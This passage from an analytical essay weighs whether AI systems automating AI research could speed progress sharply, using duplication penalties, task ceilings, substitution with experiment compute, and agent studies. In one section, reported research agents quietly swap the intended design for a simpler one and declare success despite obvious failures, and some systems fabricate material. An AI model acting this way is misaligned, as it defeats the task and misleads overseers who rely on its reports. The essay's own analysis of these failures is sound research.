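where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, δ is a constant and β records how much harder improvements become to find as A rises. The exponent λ is the duplication penalty. At the moment when effort increases, A hasn't yet changed, so multiplying effort by 900 multiplies the pace of progress by 900^λ. If λ is 1, researchers never get in one another's way and progress is 900 times as fast. If λ is 0.5, it is 30 times as fast, and if λ is 0.3, about 8 times.

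One reason for the penalty is that people working at the same time have the same ideas. Thirty researchers who all think sparse attention looks promising may spend a month on thirty similar versions of it and learn little more than one of them would have learned alone. Another reason is that some research depends on earlier results. If the best way to train a sparse model depends on which version works, the researchers responsible for training must either wait or guess. Large groups also spend time finding out what everybody else has done.

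AI systems doing research could duplicate one another's work more than people do, because copies of one model have the same training and are likely to produce the same ideas. A laboratory could give each copy a different assignment, but someone would have to think of enough worthwhile ones. On the other hand, copies could read one another's notes in full and immediately, which no human team can do. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* suggests that they might even share their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words. It is hard to tell whether the duplication or the better communication would have the larger effect.

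### Faster thinkers and more thinkers

Thirty researchers working for a year have to start most of their projects without knowing how the others will turn out. One researcher who thinks 30 times as fast can do the equivalent of 30 years of work in sequence, using what went wrong in each project to choose the next, without duplicating a colleague's work. So it is reasonable to apply the penalty to the number of copies but not to their speed. The table shows how much this matters for the 900-fold increase, still without any limit from chips.

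| λ | Penalty on copies and speed | Penalty on copies only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 times the pace | 83 times |
| 0.5 | 30 times | 164 times |
| 0.6 | 59 times | 231 times |

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes the same distinction between more researchers and faster ones in one of its estimates, and accounts for fixed experiment compute by giving labour an elasticity of 0.5. With λ at 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or about 2.8. Having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. That figure would be about 8 if λ applied to speed as well, and the paper is inconsistent on this point, because the equation behind its main simulation applies λ to all research effort. Five researchers who considered the same 900-fold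 scenario guessed that AI progress as a whole would be between 2 and 20 times as fast.

Thinking faster has a limited advantage because it doesn't make a training run finish sooner. A system that thinks 30 times as fast as a person could do a month's thinking during a one-day run. But if its next decision depends on the run's result, it must wait or start something else, and starting many things at once brings back some of the duplicated work that speed was supposed to avoid.

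Running copies of a model faster also reduces the total output from the same chips. To write each token, a chip must read the model's weights, the numbers set by training, from memory. For Kimi K2.6 this is about 500 gigabytes, but many copies running together in a batch can share one reading. Larger batches therefore produce more text per chip but make each copy slower, so a company that wants faster copies must use smaller batches.

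Today's systems may be unable to run a copy at thirty times human speed. If a copy needed only one token for each word a person would think, it would have to write about 250 tokens a second. If it needed 300,000 tokens for an hour of human work, as in the example, it would have to write 2,500 a second. When Epoch AI fitted its calculations to measured runs, it found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds at each step, which by itself limits a copy to 200 steps a second. Guessing several tokens ahead at each step might let it write about 600 tokens a second. A laboratory could still get 900 times its present labour, but more of the gain would have to come from running additional copies, where the duplication penalty is greatest.

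### What evidence there is for λ

Past AI progress isn't enough to estimate λ separately from β. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). This rate stays steady only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Steady growth in efficiency therefore gives only the ratio of λ to β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has the same problem and notes that its data can't identify λ alone.

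If research effort has doubled every year and algorithmic efficiency has doubled twice a year, then a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.3 and a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.15 both fit the record. Yet a sudden 900-fold increase in effort would make progress 59 times as fast in the first case and only 8 times as fast in the second. Laboratories have added researchers gradually, so they have never tested a sudden increase, which would distinguish the two cases.

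*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses 0.6 for λ, but treats it as very uncertain. Combining λ with labour's elasticity gives a central value of 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. At the bottom of this range, 900 times the labour makes progress about 3 times as fast, and at the top about 59 times as fast. Some of this uncertainty is about chips rather than duplication.

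Companies can run small experiments that compare one AI agent with several on the same task. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol working alone with a setting that coordinates four agents by default. With the multi-agent setting, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 88.8% to 91.9%. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it rose from 90.4% to 92.2%. On SEC-Bench Pro, where the model has to demonstrate security flaws in complex software, it rose from 71.2% to 74.3%. The coordinated agents also finished sooner.

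These gains are modest for four agents, which removed about 28% of the failures on Terminal-Bench and only 11% on SEC-Bench Pro. But the percentage of problems solved doesn't measure the rate of progress, and the tasks a model still fails may be ones that more agents of the same kind can't solve. The four agents also work together on a single problem, whereas a laboratory could give its copies thousands of different ones. A better test would give teams of different sizes the same number of months and chips for a real research programme and compare how far each got. Without such a test, any value of λ is largely a guess.

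### Quality and quantity

The discussion so far has treated all workers as equally capable, so that twice as many copies supply twice the labour. Karthik Tadepalli objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). The standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and proposes tracking two things separately: how many tasks AI systems can do at all, and how much of those tasks they do for a given amount of compute. In his model, improving only one of them is never enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

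He seems right about the students, though numbers can sometimes make up for skill. Suppose weak researchers each have an independent 1% chance of finding a particular improvement. With 300 of them, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But if none of them understands the problem well enough to have the idea, adding more researchers won't help. And if they all make the same mistake, a real risk with copies of one model, 300 attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one.

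If 300 weak researchers replace one good one, somebody also has to recognise the good idea among their 300. A mathematical proof can be easy to check, but checking an idea in AI research usually means running an experiment. The replacement may therefore require 300 trial runs where a few would have been enough. When the stock of chips is fixed, researcher quality matters more than a count of researchers suggests, because better researchers need fewer experiments.

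An AGI-level system, as defined here, is more capable than a first-year student, but the objection still matters because a million systems that each match an ordinary researcher may not match an outstanding one. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* expects the best human researcher to be worth "much more than 30 average human researchers", without specifying how much more. This comparison still assumes that enough average researchers could replace the best one, which Tadepalli denies for some tasks.

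Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate such a rate. They write effective AI labour as

N = C^γ × K,

where K is the inference compute spent on research, C is the capability of the model and γ says how much capability is worth relative to quantity. They measure C so that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies it by e, about 2.72. From work by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) on trading the compute that trains a model against the compute that runs it, they get a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. One more point is then worth 16% to 35% more copies. To replace a model that scores ten points higher, a company would need between 4.5 and 20 times as many copies of the weaker one.

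Their other estimates imply that doubling a model's training compute raises its score by about 4.5 points, which works out to the equivalent of running two to four times as many copies. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates a somewhat higher range, from about 3 times as many copies, based on small machine-learning experiments, to nearly 6 times, based on studies of human productivity. The paper settles on 4. On both estimates, a gain in training efficiency is better used to build a better model than to run more copies of the old one, since doubling training efficiency would at most double the number of copies.

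The value of γ is weak evidence, however. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it comes from dividing the results of two studies, which used different tasks and generations of models, and that it is out of date. Models in 2023 could make little use of extra thinking time on long problems. The formula is also open to Tadepalli's objection, because it allows a large enough K to make up for any shortfall in C. Even if the average exchange rate across benchmark questions is accurate, it might not hold for the one hard idea that a research programme needs.

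Estimates of how fast AI labour is growing depend heavily on this exchange rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. If human labour grows by 4% a year, AI labour must be growing about twentyfold a year. But the paper attributes this growth to better models, more efficient inference and more chips, so a twentyfold rise in labour isn't a twentyfold rise in the number of copies. If the stock of chips were fixed and improvements in quality weren't counted, growth would be much slower.

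*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports a rough guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, at how these gains might divide. A millionfold increase in effective compute might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. The extra copies and speed together amount to a 4,000-fold increase in labour. Any further gain has to come from quality, which nobody can measure reliably.

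## Research steps that AI does badly or not at all

Suppose a person spends ten weeks on a research project, five writing and debugging the code and five deciding what to try and working out what the results mean. If AI systems did all the coding instantly, the project would still take five weeks. Automating the coding can therefore at most double the project's speed.

More generally, if AI does a share p of the work, s times as fast as a person, the project becomes

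1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a whole computer. In the ten-week project p is 0.5, so coding ten times as fast makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and coding a thousand times as fast makes it barely 2 times as fast. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an example from inside the company. As Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote more of the code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

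A laboratory may do better than this if its researchers use the plentiful code to work differently. For example, they could build tools that make results easier to interpret, so that each discovery takes less human thought. The possible speed-up therefore depends on how far an abundance of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

### A ceiling on research effort

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* expresses this in a model of research tasks. Tadepalli adapted it from a model of economic growth that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2019. AI research consists of a very large number of tasks, and it needs all of them. A fixed number of human researchers, L, can do any task, while AI systems can do only a share α. If r(i) is the output of task i, research effort is

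R = [∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where the integral runs over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, lies between 0 and 1 here. At 0, research effort is only as large as the output of the scarcest task. At higher values, an abundance of code can partly make up for a shortage of good judgement.

Now let the supply of AI labour grow without limit. People leave the automated tasks and divide themselves among the rest, so each remaining task gets L/(1−α). Output on the automated tasks becomes enormous, and because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, their terms in the integral shrink to zero. This leaves

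R = [(1−α) × (L/(1−α))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Research effort can't exceed this ceiling, however many AI systems the laboratory runs. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of L, the effort the human researchers would supply alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 95% | 20 | 2,200 |

With σ at 0, the ceiling is ten times the effort, as in the ten-week project. With σ at 0.61, it is 370 times, and the last tenth of the work hardly seems to matter. If the duplication penalty λ is 0.6, progress would be about 4 times as fast at the lower ceiling and about 35 times as fast at the higher one. So even if we knew that AI could do 90% of research tasks, we couldn't say whether to expect a moderate speed-up or an enormous one. If AI could do only 50% of them, progress would be at most about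 three times as fast, even with σ at 0.61.

Getting close to a high ceiling also takes a great deal of AI labour. Suppose AI systems supply 900 times as much labour as the human researchers. With σ at 0.61, research effort rises about 200-fold if AI can do 90% of tasks, well short of the ceiling of 370. If AI can do only half of them, effort rises 5.8-fold, just below the ceiling of 5.9. A laboratory whose AI can do only half the tasks would gain almost nothing from more AI workers, but a lot from a model that could do a few more tasks.

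The evidence for σ is poor. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of AI's effects on the economy and tries values from 0 to 0.83. Such models draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy, which may be weak evidence about whether more code can replace better judgement in an AI laboratory.

The share α is also hard to observe, since nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to infer how α changes. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The ceiling would then rise about 2.5-fold per doubling if σ is 0, and tenfold if σ is 0.61.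 The weak point is the assumption that longer tasks are always harder. A researcher may need only five minutes to choose between two experiments, but an AI system that can complete a twelve-hour coding task may still choose the wrong one.

### The marginal return to intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that people should ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, which he called the marginal return to intelligence, and what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. Benjamin Jones, one of the economists behind the growth model, tries to calculate that return in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). His "machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI.

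A small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of research spending. Equipment and other non-labour costs make up about a third of R&D spending in rich countries, so making the machines 1% more productive would speed up research by about a third of one per cent. Further improvements help less, because the tasks that people do become a larger obstacle. With bottlenecks equivalent to a σ of 0.5, even infinitely productive machines would make progress only 2.25 times as fast if they did no more tasks than they do now. If AI accounts for only half of what the machines do, the limit is 1.44 times the current speed.

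Extending AI to more tasks helps much more. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress could be up to 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90%, up to 225 times. A tenfold speed-up is possible only once machines have taken over about half of the human tasks. To reach it, they would need to be roughly 100 times as productive as now if they took over 60% of those tasks, or about 10 times if they took over 80%. Jones concludes that millions of artificial geniuses would not transform research if they could do only a minority of the work.

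Jones has some evidence that bottlenecks are this strong. In 2019 he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how the contributions of team members combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found bottlenecks everywhere, with a median equivalent to a σ of about 0.5. But that study compared people with other people, so it is only indirect evidence about people and machines. Jones also gives an example from his own field, economics. His computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly that much.

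The matrix example may not tell us much about AI researchers, because inverting matrices is only one narrow step. A system that did nearly all the thinking would remove most of the bottlenecks. Jones himself expects that superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where almost every task is thinking. AI research is similar to software design, apart from its experiments. An AGI-level system, as defined here, leaves no thinking that only people can do, so 1−α falls to zero and the human ceiling disappears. The ceilings apply to systems that fall short of this definition at some step, as today's systems appear to.

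### Where research agents fail

Early attempts to automate whole research projects often failed because the AI systems proposed novel ideas but had trouble implementing them reliably. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) summarises several such studies.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to get from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper with little human help. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas by combining published papers, planned the experiments and assessed the results, while Claude models wrote and ran the code. People chose the four ideas after consulting the researchers who wrote the original papers. Three of the attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on why one method of detecting "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safety training) can fail. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted 48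 of 254 submissions, including this one.

One of the failed projects tried to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a planning method that searches through possible actions. Training hit time limits after 1% of its steps, so the coding agent replaced the design with a simpler, standard one. The new code was more likely to run, but it no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra saw this repeatedly, and also saw agents declare success despite obvious failures. Four attempts with models from 2025 can't show how often such failures happen now. People also stopped most of the failing experiments, so the agents had few chances to recover.

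By the middle of 2026, the engineering had become much less of a problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when tables of data have changed too much for a model's predictions to be reliable. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

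The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed help only with one bug in the software that ran them, although nine of eleven project collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses were close to the ones the authors had started with, so a lack of ideas doesn't explain the result. The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and abandoned the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five. When an AI reviewer criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Their own reviewer rejected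 every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision.

The agents had six days, while the original research took months, but both agents finished early and used less than half of their model budget. More time or budget would probably not have helped much. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The evidence is still only five runs, two of them pilots, on two questions. The team plans a larger study with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

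*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) has a much larger sample of 800 runs on 100 research tasks in seven fields, using eight combinations of model and agent software. An AI judge sorted the failures into 45 patterns, and human experts checked its work on 50 of the runs. The main patterns appeared in all eight systems, which suggests that a laboratory couldn't avoid them by running several companies' models side by side. However, some systems fabricated material much more often than others, so developers can probably reduce that fault.

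### Research taste

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run an experiment but were bad at judging whether it was the right one, or whether a poor result was a reason to give up. These judgements are a large part of research taste. Anthropic has tried to measure how well its models make them.

One test used 129 moments from real working sessions between January and March 2026 at which a researcher using Claude had taken an unproductive detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's suggestion was better. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best in April 2026, 64% of the time.

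Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% held in general, researchers would have to choose badly at over two-thirds of their decisions for a model to make the better choice more than half the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models faced the same moments. But a Claude model judged the suggestions, and choosing the next step in a session is easier than choosing what to work on for the next six months.

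A small staff survey also suggests that Mythos Preview fell short of a human researcher. Only one of the 18 people surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, according to the forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

Anthropic argues that poor taste would hold AI research back less than one might think, because ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic estimates that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5%, the ceiling would be 20 times the present effort even with σ at 0. With λ at 0.6, progress could then be about six times as fast.

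That calculation assumes the human share stays at 5%, which it may not. Jones notes that new research tools can create new tasks for people. If AI systems produce ten times as many results, someone has to decide which of them to believe, and the code-review bottleneck at Anthropic is an early case of this. Anthropic also says its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Choosing among them takes taste, so demand for taste may grow as the number of results, ideas and tools increases.

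AI systems might acquire taste, as they learned to explain jokes after failing at it for years. Anthropic considers this possible and treats its 64% result as an early sign. But the training data may lack the necessary examples. Trehan and Chopra cite Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 Pro on open mathematical problems and found that models were often too confident in existing methods. Published mathematics rarely explains why an obvious approach fails, so a model trained on it learns mainly from approaches that worked. Much the same is presumably true of published AI research. AI companies have their own records of failed experiments, though, and could train on those.

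Developers could also train models on research itself. *ML-AutoResearch* describes a way to automatically generate and check complete machine-learning research tasks for models to practise on. For open-ended questions, the training would need a reliable way to tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. However, both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

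### Narrow and broad skill

AI systems do much better when a program can score the result. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap a method closed between the performance of the weak supervisor and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized production models.

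Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow skill at optimising AI research benchmarks from broad skill at the wider range of economically valuable tasks. They describe two ways progress could be narrow. AI systems might rapidly get better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Or they might get better at only some kinds of algorithmic improvement, and the remaining kinds would then slow AI research too.

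*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues for the first possibility. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that programming is unusual because the internet is full of programs, whereas for most jobs it has only descriptions and advice. He compares training on such material to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Automated researchers confined to a data centre could raise benchmark scores, but they could not tell whether the next model had become better at running a company.

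One objection is that better algorithms could learn from much less data. Reed replies that this doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. He doubts that a simulator could supply it, because building one would require knowing in advance how customers or voters will react. Another objection is that AI researchers could invent a system that learns on the job. Reed replies that they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method worked best. This seems too strong, because a laboratory could test a method on unfamiliar games, programming languages and scientific datasets, and success across all of them would be some evidence that it worked elsewhere. Reed describes part of his case as a guess.

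Narrow gains can also spill over into other tasks. GPT-2 and its successors were trained on the narrow, easily measured task of predicting text, and they also learned to translate, summarise and program. An improvement like sparse attention would make training cheaper whether the text was about software or medicine. Anthropic expects that systems capable of automating AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science, but it offers no test of this. Reed thinks that such spillovers were typical of earlier models and that companies now have to build many skills one at a time, with practice tasks made for each. The most helpful experiment would be to let AI researchers improve a model against one set of measures and then test it on work that none of those measures cover. Neither side has results from such an experiment.

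Even if Reed is right, algorithmic efficiency could still rise very quickly, since he assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems can do all of AI research. The second possibility that Cunningham and colleagues raise is a bigger threat to the speed-up itself. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a well-defined score. If nearly all of it is improving such scores, the agents' poor judgement on the two NeurIPS questions may matter little to those companies.

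## How far experiment compute limits extra labour

An AI system with perfect judgement about which experiments to run would still need compute to run them. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 trial runs a month, and its researchers propose 300. If AI systems raise the number of proposals to 300,000, the laboratory can still test only 100. It gains only if the best 100 of the 300,000 ideas are better than the best 100 of the 300, and if it can recognise them before testing them.

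Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, treats compute bottlenecks as the best objection to the idea that AI labour alone could make progress accelerate. Davidson imagines a sceptic who says that nobody can predict which methods will succeed, so researchers have to run experiments, which take chips. An optimist answers that AI systems could make every experiment as efficient as possible, keeping progress fast. The sceptic replies that ideas get harder to find, so once nobody can make the experiments more efficient, each discovery takes more of them and progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down.

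### Labour and compute in one function

Economists often describe how well one input replaces another with a "constant elasticity of substitution" function, or CES for short. For AI research it is

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

R is research effort, L is labour and E is experiment compute, with L and E both set to 1 at today's levels. The weight a is labour's share of research spending today, if the laboratory divides its budget well. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The exponent ρ is σ rewritten to simplify the algebra, and it is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. As σ approaches 1, the function approaches R = L^a × E^(1−a).

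The two imaginary laboratories that looked alike for small increases in labour are both CES laboratories with a weight of one third. σ is 1 for the one whose effort keeps growing and 0.5 for the one that can never gain more than 50%.

With the same 900-fold increase in labour, L rises to 900 while E stays at 1. If a is one third and σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and R = (30/3 + 2/3)², or about 114. If σ is 0.83, then ρ is −0.2 and R = (0.257/3 + 2/3)^(−5), or about 4.2. The table also shows the effect on the pace of progress with a duplication penalty λ of 0.6, and the effect of adding more AI researchers afterwards.

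| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour | Pace of progress if λ = 0.6 | Extra effort from a further 10% of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 1.9 times | 1.5 times | 0.06% |
| 0.83 | 4.2 times | 2.3 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 9.7 times | 3.9 times | 3.2% |
| 2 | 114 times | 17 times | 9.4% |

Today, 10% more labour raises effort by about 3% in all four cases. After the 900-fold increase, a further 10% raises effort by 9% in one case and by almost nothing in another. With σ at 0.61, most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in labour, which raises effort to 1.6 times today's level. A further 90-fold increase raises it only to 1.9 times today's level.

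The values 0.61 and 0.83 are the central value and upper limit in GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses them for substitution between research tasks, not between labour and experiment compute, so they are only illustrative here.

### The ceiling

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour and E at 1, all that remains of the function is

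R = (1 − a)^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1−σ)).

With a labour weight of one third, the ceiling is 1.9 if σ is 0.61 and 7.6 if σ is 0.83. There is no ceiling if σ is 1 or more.

Davidson's Forethought note gives a ceiling of about 30 for a σ of 0.83. He gets it by setting the labour weight at one half, which makes the ceiling 2^5, or 32. AI companies plainly want both more chips and more top researchers, which supports giving each input more than a negligible weight but doesn't show that the two matter equally. Even with σ fixed at 0.83, the ceiling could be anywhere from 2.3 to 14 if labour's share is between 15% and 41%, the range that OpenAI's reported spending for 2024 allows.

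Davidson also applies the function directly to the pace of progress, whereas the calculations here apply it to research effort and then adjust for duplicated work. With λ at 0.6, a ceiling of 32 on effort becomes a ceiling of 8 on pace, and a ceiling of 7.6 becomes 3.4.

Davidson's note responds to an argument by Epoch AI, which pointed out that labour and capital substitute poorly for each other in much of the economy. For example, it cited Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate that σ is 0.7 in American manufacturing. It concluded that with a σ this low, an acceleration driven by software would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't reproduce that figure exactly, but he calculated that a σ of 0.7 would limit progress to about 6 times today's speed. With labour's weight at one third, the ceiling would be below 3. He had also heard that economists' estimates of ρ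 run from −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal weights puts the ceiling between about 2 and about 100.

### What AI companies' choices suggest

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

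Their method relies on prices. A company that wants its research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. With w as the wage and p as the price of compute, the CES function implies that

ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant.

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and σ is 0.5, the company uses about three times as much compute per employee, so its compute bill falls relative to its wage bill. If σ is 2, it uses a hundred times as much, and its compute bill rises tenfold relative to its wage bill. Researchers can therefore estimate σ from how companies responded to falling compute prices.

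Whitfill and Wu first applied this equation to raw computing power. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had increased their use of it more than proportionally. The resulting σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for errors in the underlying data. On this estimate, labour can easily replace compute. With labour's weight at one third, 900 times the labour would raise research effort about 160-fold.

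They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. If frontier models become a thousand times larger while computation becomes ten times cheaper, an experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier size costs a hundred times more. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and companies had responded by spending relatively more on them, as a company would if it couldn't easily manage with fewer experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 after allowing for data errors). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

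The same 27 observations imply either a very large gain from extra labour or none at all, depending on whether the compute input is adjusted for the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the version that uses raw compute. If it were correct, the adjustment should not have changed σ, but it changed σ greatly.

But the frontier-experiments version has a serious problem of its own. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, the reported ratio at OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit, which accounts for 98% of the variation, is less impressive than it looks.

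The error in the fixed ratio probably varied from year to year, since companies that grew this fast are unlikely to have kept the same balance between research and training for a decade. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, it would do little harm. The other data are rough too. The headcounts include people who do no research. The wages came from company accounts for DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI until 2018, but most of the rest came from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

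Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. That description fits the frontier-experiments version, where σ always stays close to zero or below it, but it fits the raw-compute version less well. With only data from 2020 onwards, σ for raw compute falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below 1 is quite possible. With a different calculation of the price of compute, it falls to 0.89. When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling on how far extra labour can raise effort, and when σ is above 1 there is none. With σ at 0.89 and a labour weight of one third, 900 times the labour raises effort less than sixfold, and no amount of labour can raise it more than about thirtyfold.

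The low estimate isn't precise either. Its 95% range, allowing for data errors, reaches about 0.7, the figure for American manufacturing. The study is most useful for identifying the question that matters, which is whether researchers need experiments that grow along with the frontier.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues called Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They also doubt that anybody knows the right form of the function, because it depends on how AI researchers differ from human ones and on how much greater intelligence helps. They would rather measure directly how research responds to better AI, and they ask companies to publish their spending on experiment compute in each area of research. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still reported estimates ranging from no substitution between labour and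 research compute to easy substitution.

### Reasons to expect a weaker limit

Davidson argues in a Forethought note that economists' estimates of σ are too low for AI research, partly because they come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two. Nobody has tested the CES function over a 900-fold change, and economists chose it more for its convenient mathematics than for its fit to such data. This is a good reason to distrust any precise ceiling, but the true limit could just as well be stricter than the function implies as weaker.

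A more specific argument is that extra labour becomes more useful when there is time to reorganise work around it. A factory that doubles its workforce overnight has no machines for the new workers, but over several years its owners can redesign production to use them. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this explains why σ appears to be close to 1 over long periods even when short-run estimates are lower. Davidson thinks AI systems that think very fast could redesign AI research in days or weeks. But they would have to find out which new ways of working give reliable results, and that could itself take large experiments. For example, a laboratory that wants to replace big runs with small ones needs some big runs to check that the small ones predict their results.

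Davidson also points out that economic studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times. Cleverness is a promising way round a shortage of chips because it can increase how much researchers learn from each experiment. A researcher who learns as much from one run as a colleague does from three has in effect tripled E, and the ceiling rises with E.

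Davidson bases his estimate of σ mainly on his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, of how much abundant labour could speed up progress. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up progress by a factor of less than 10, and somewhat implausible that the factor would be less than 30. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe that the ceiling on this speed-up is low.

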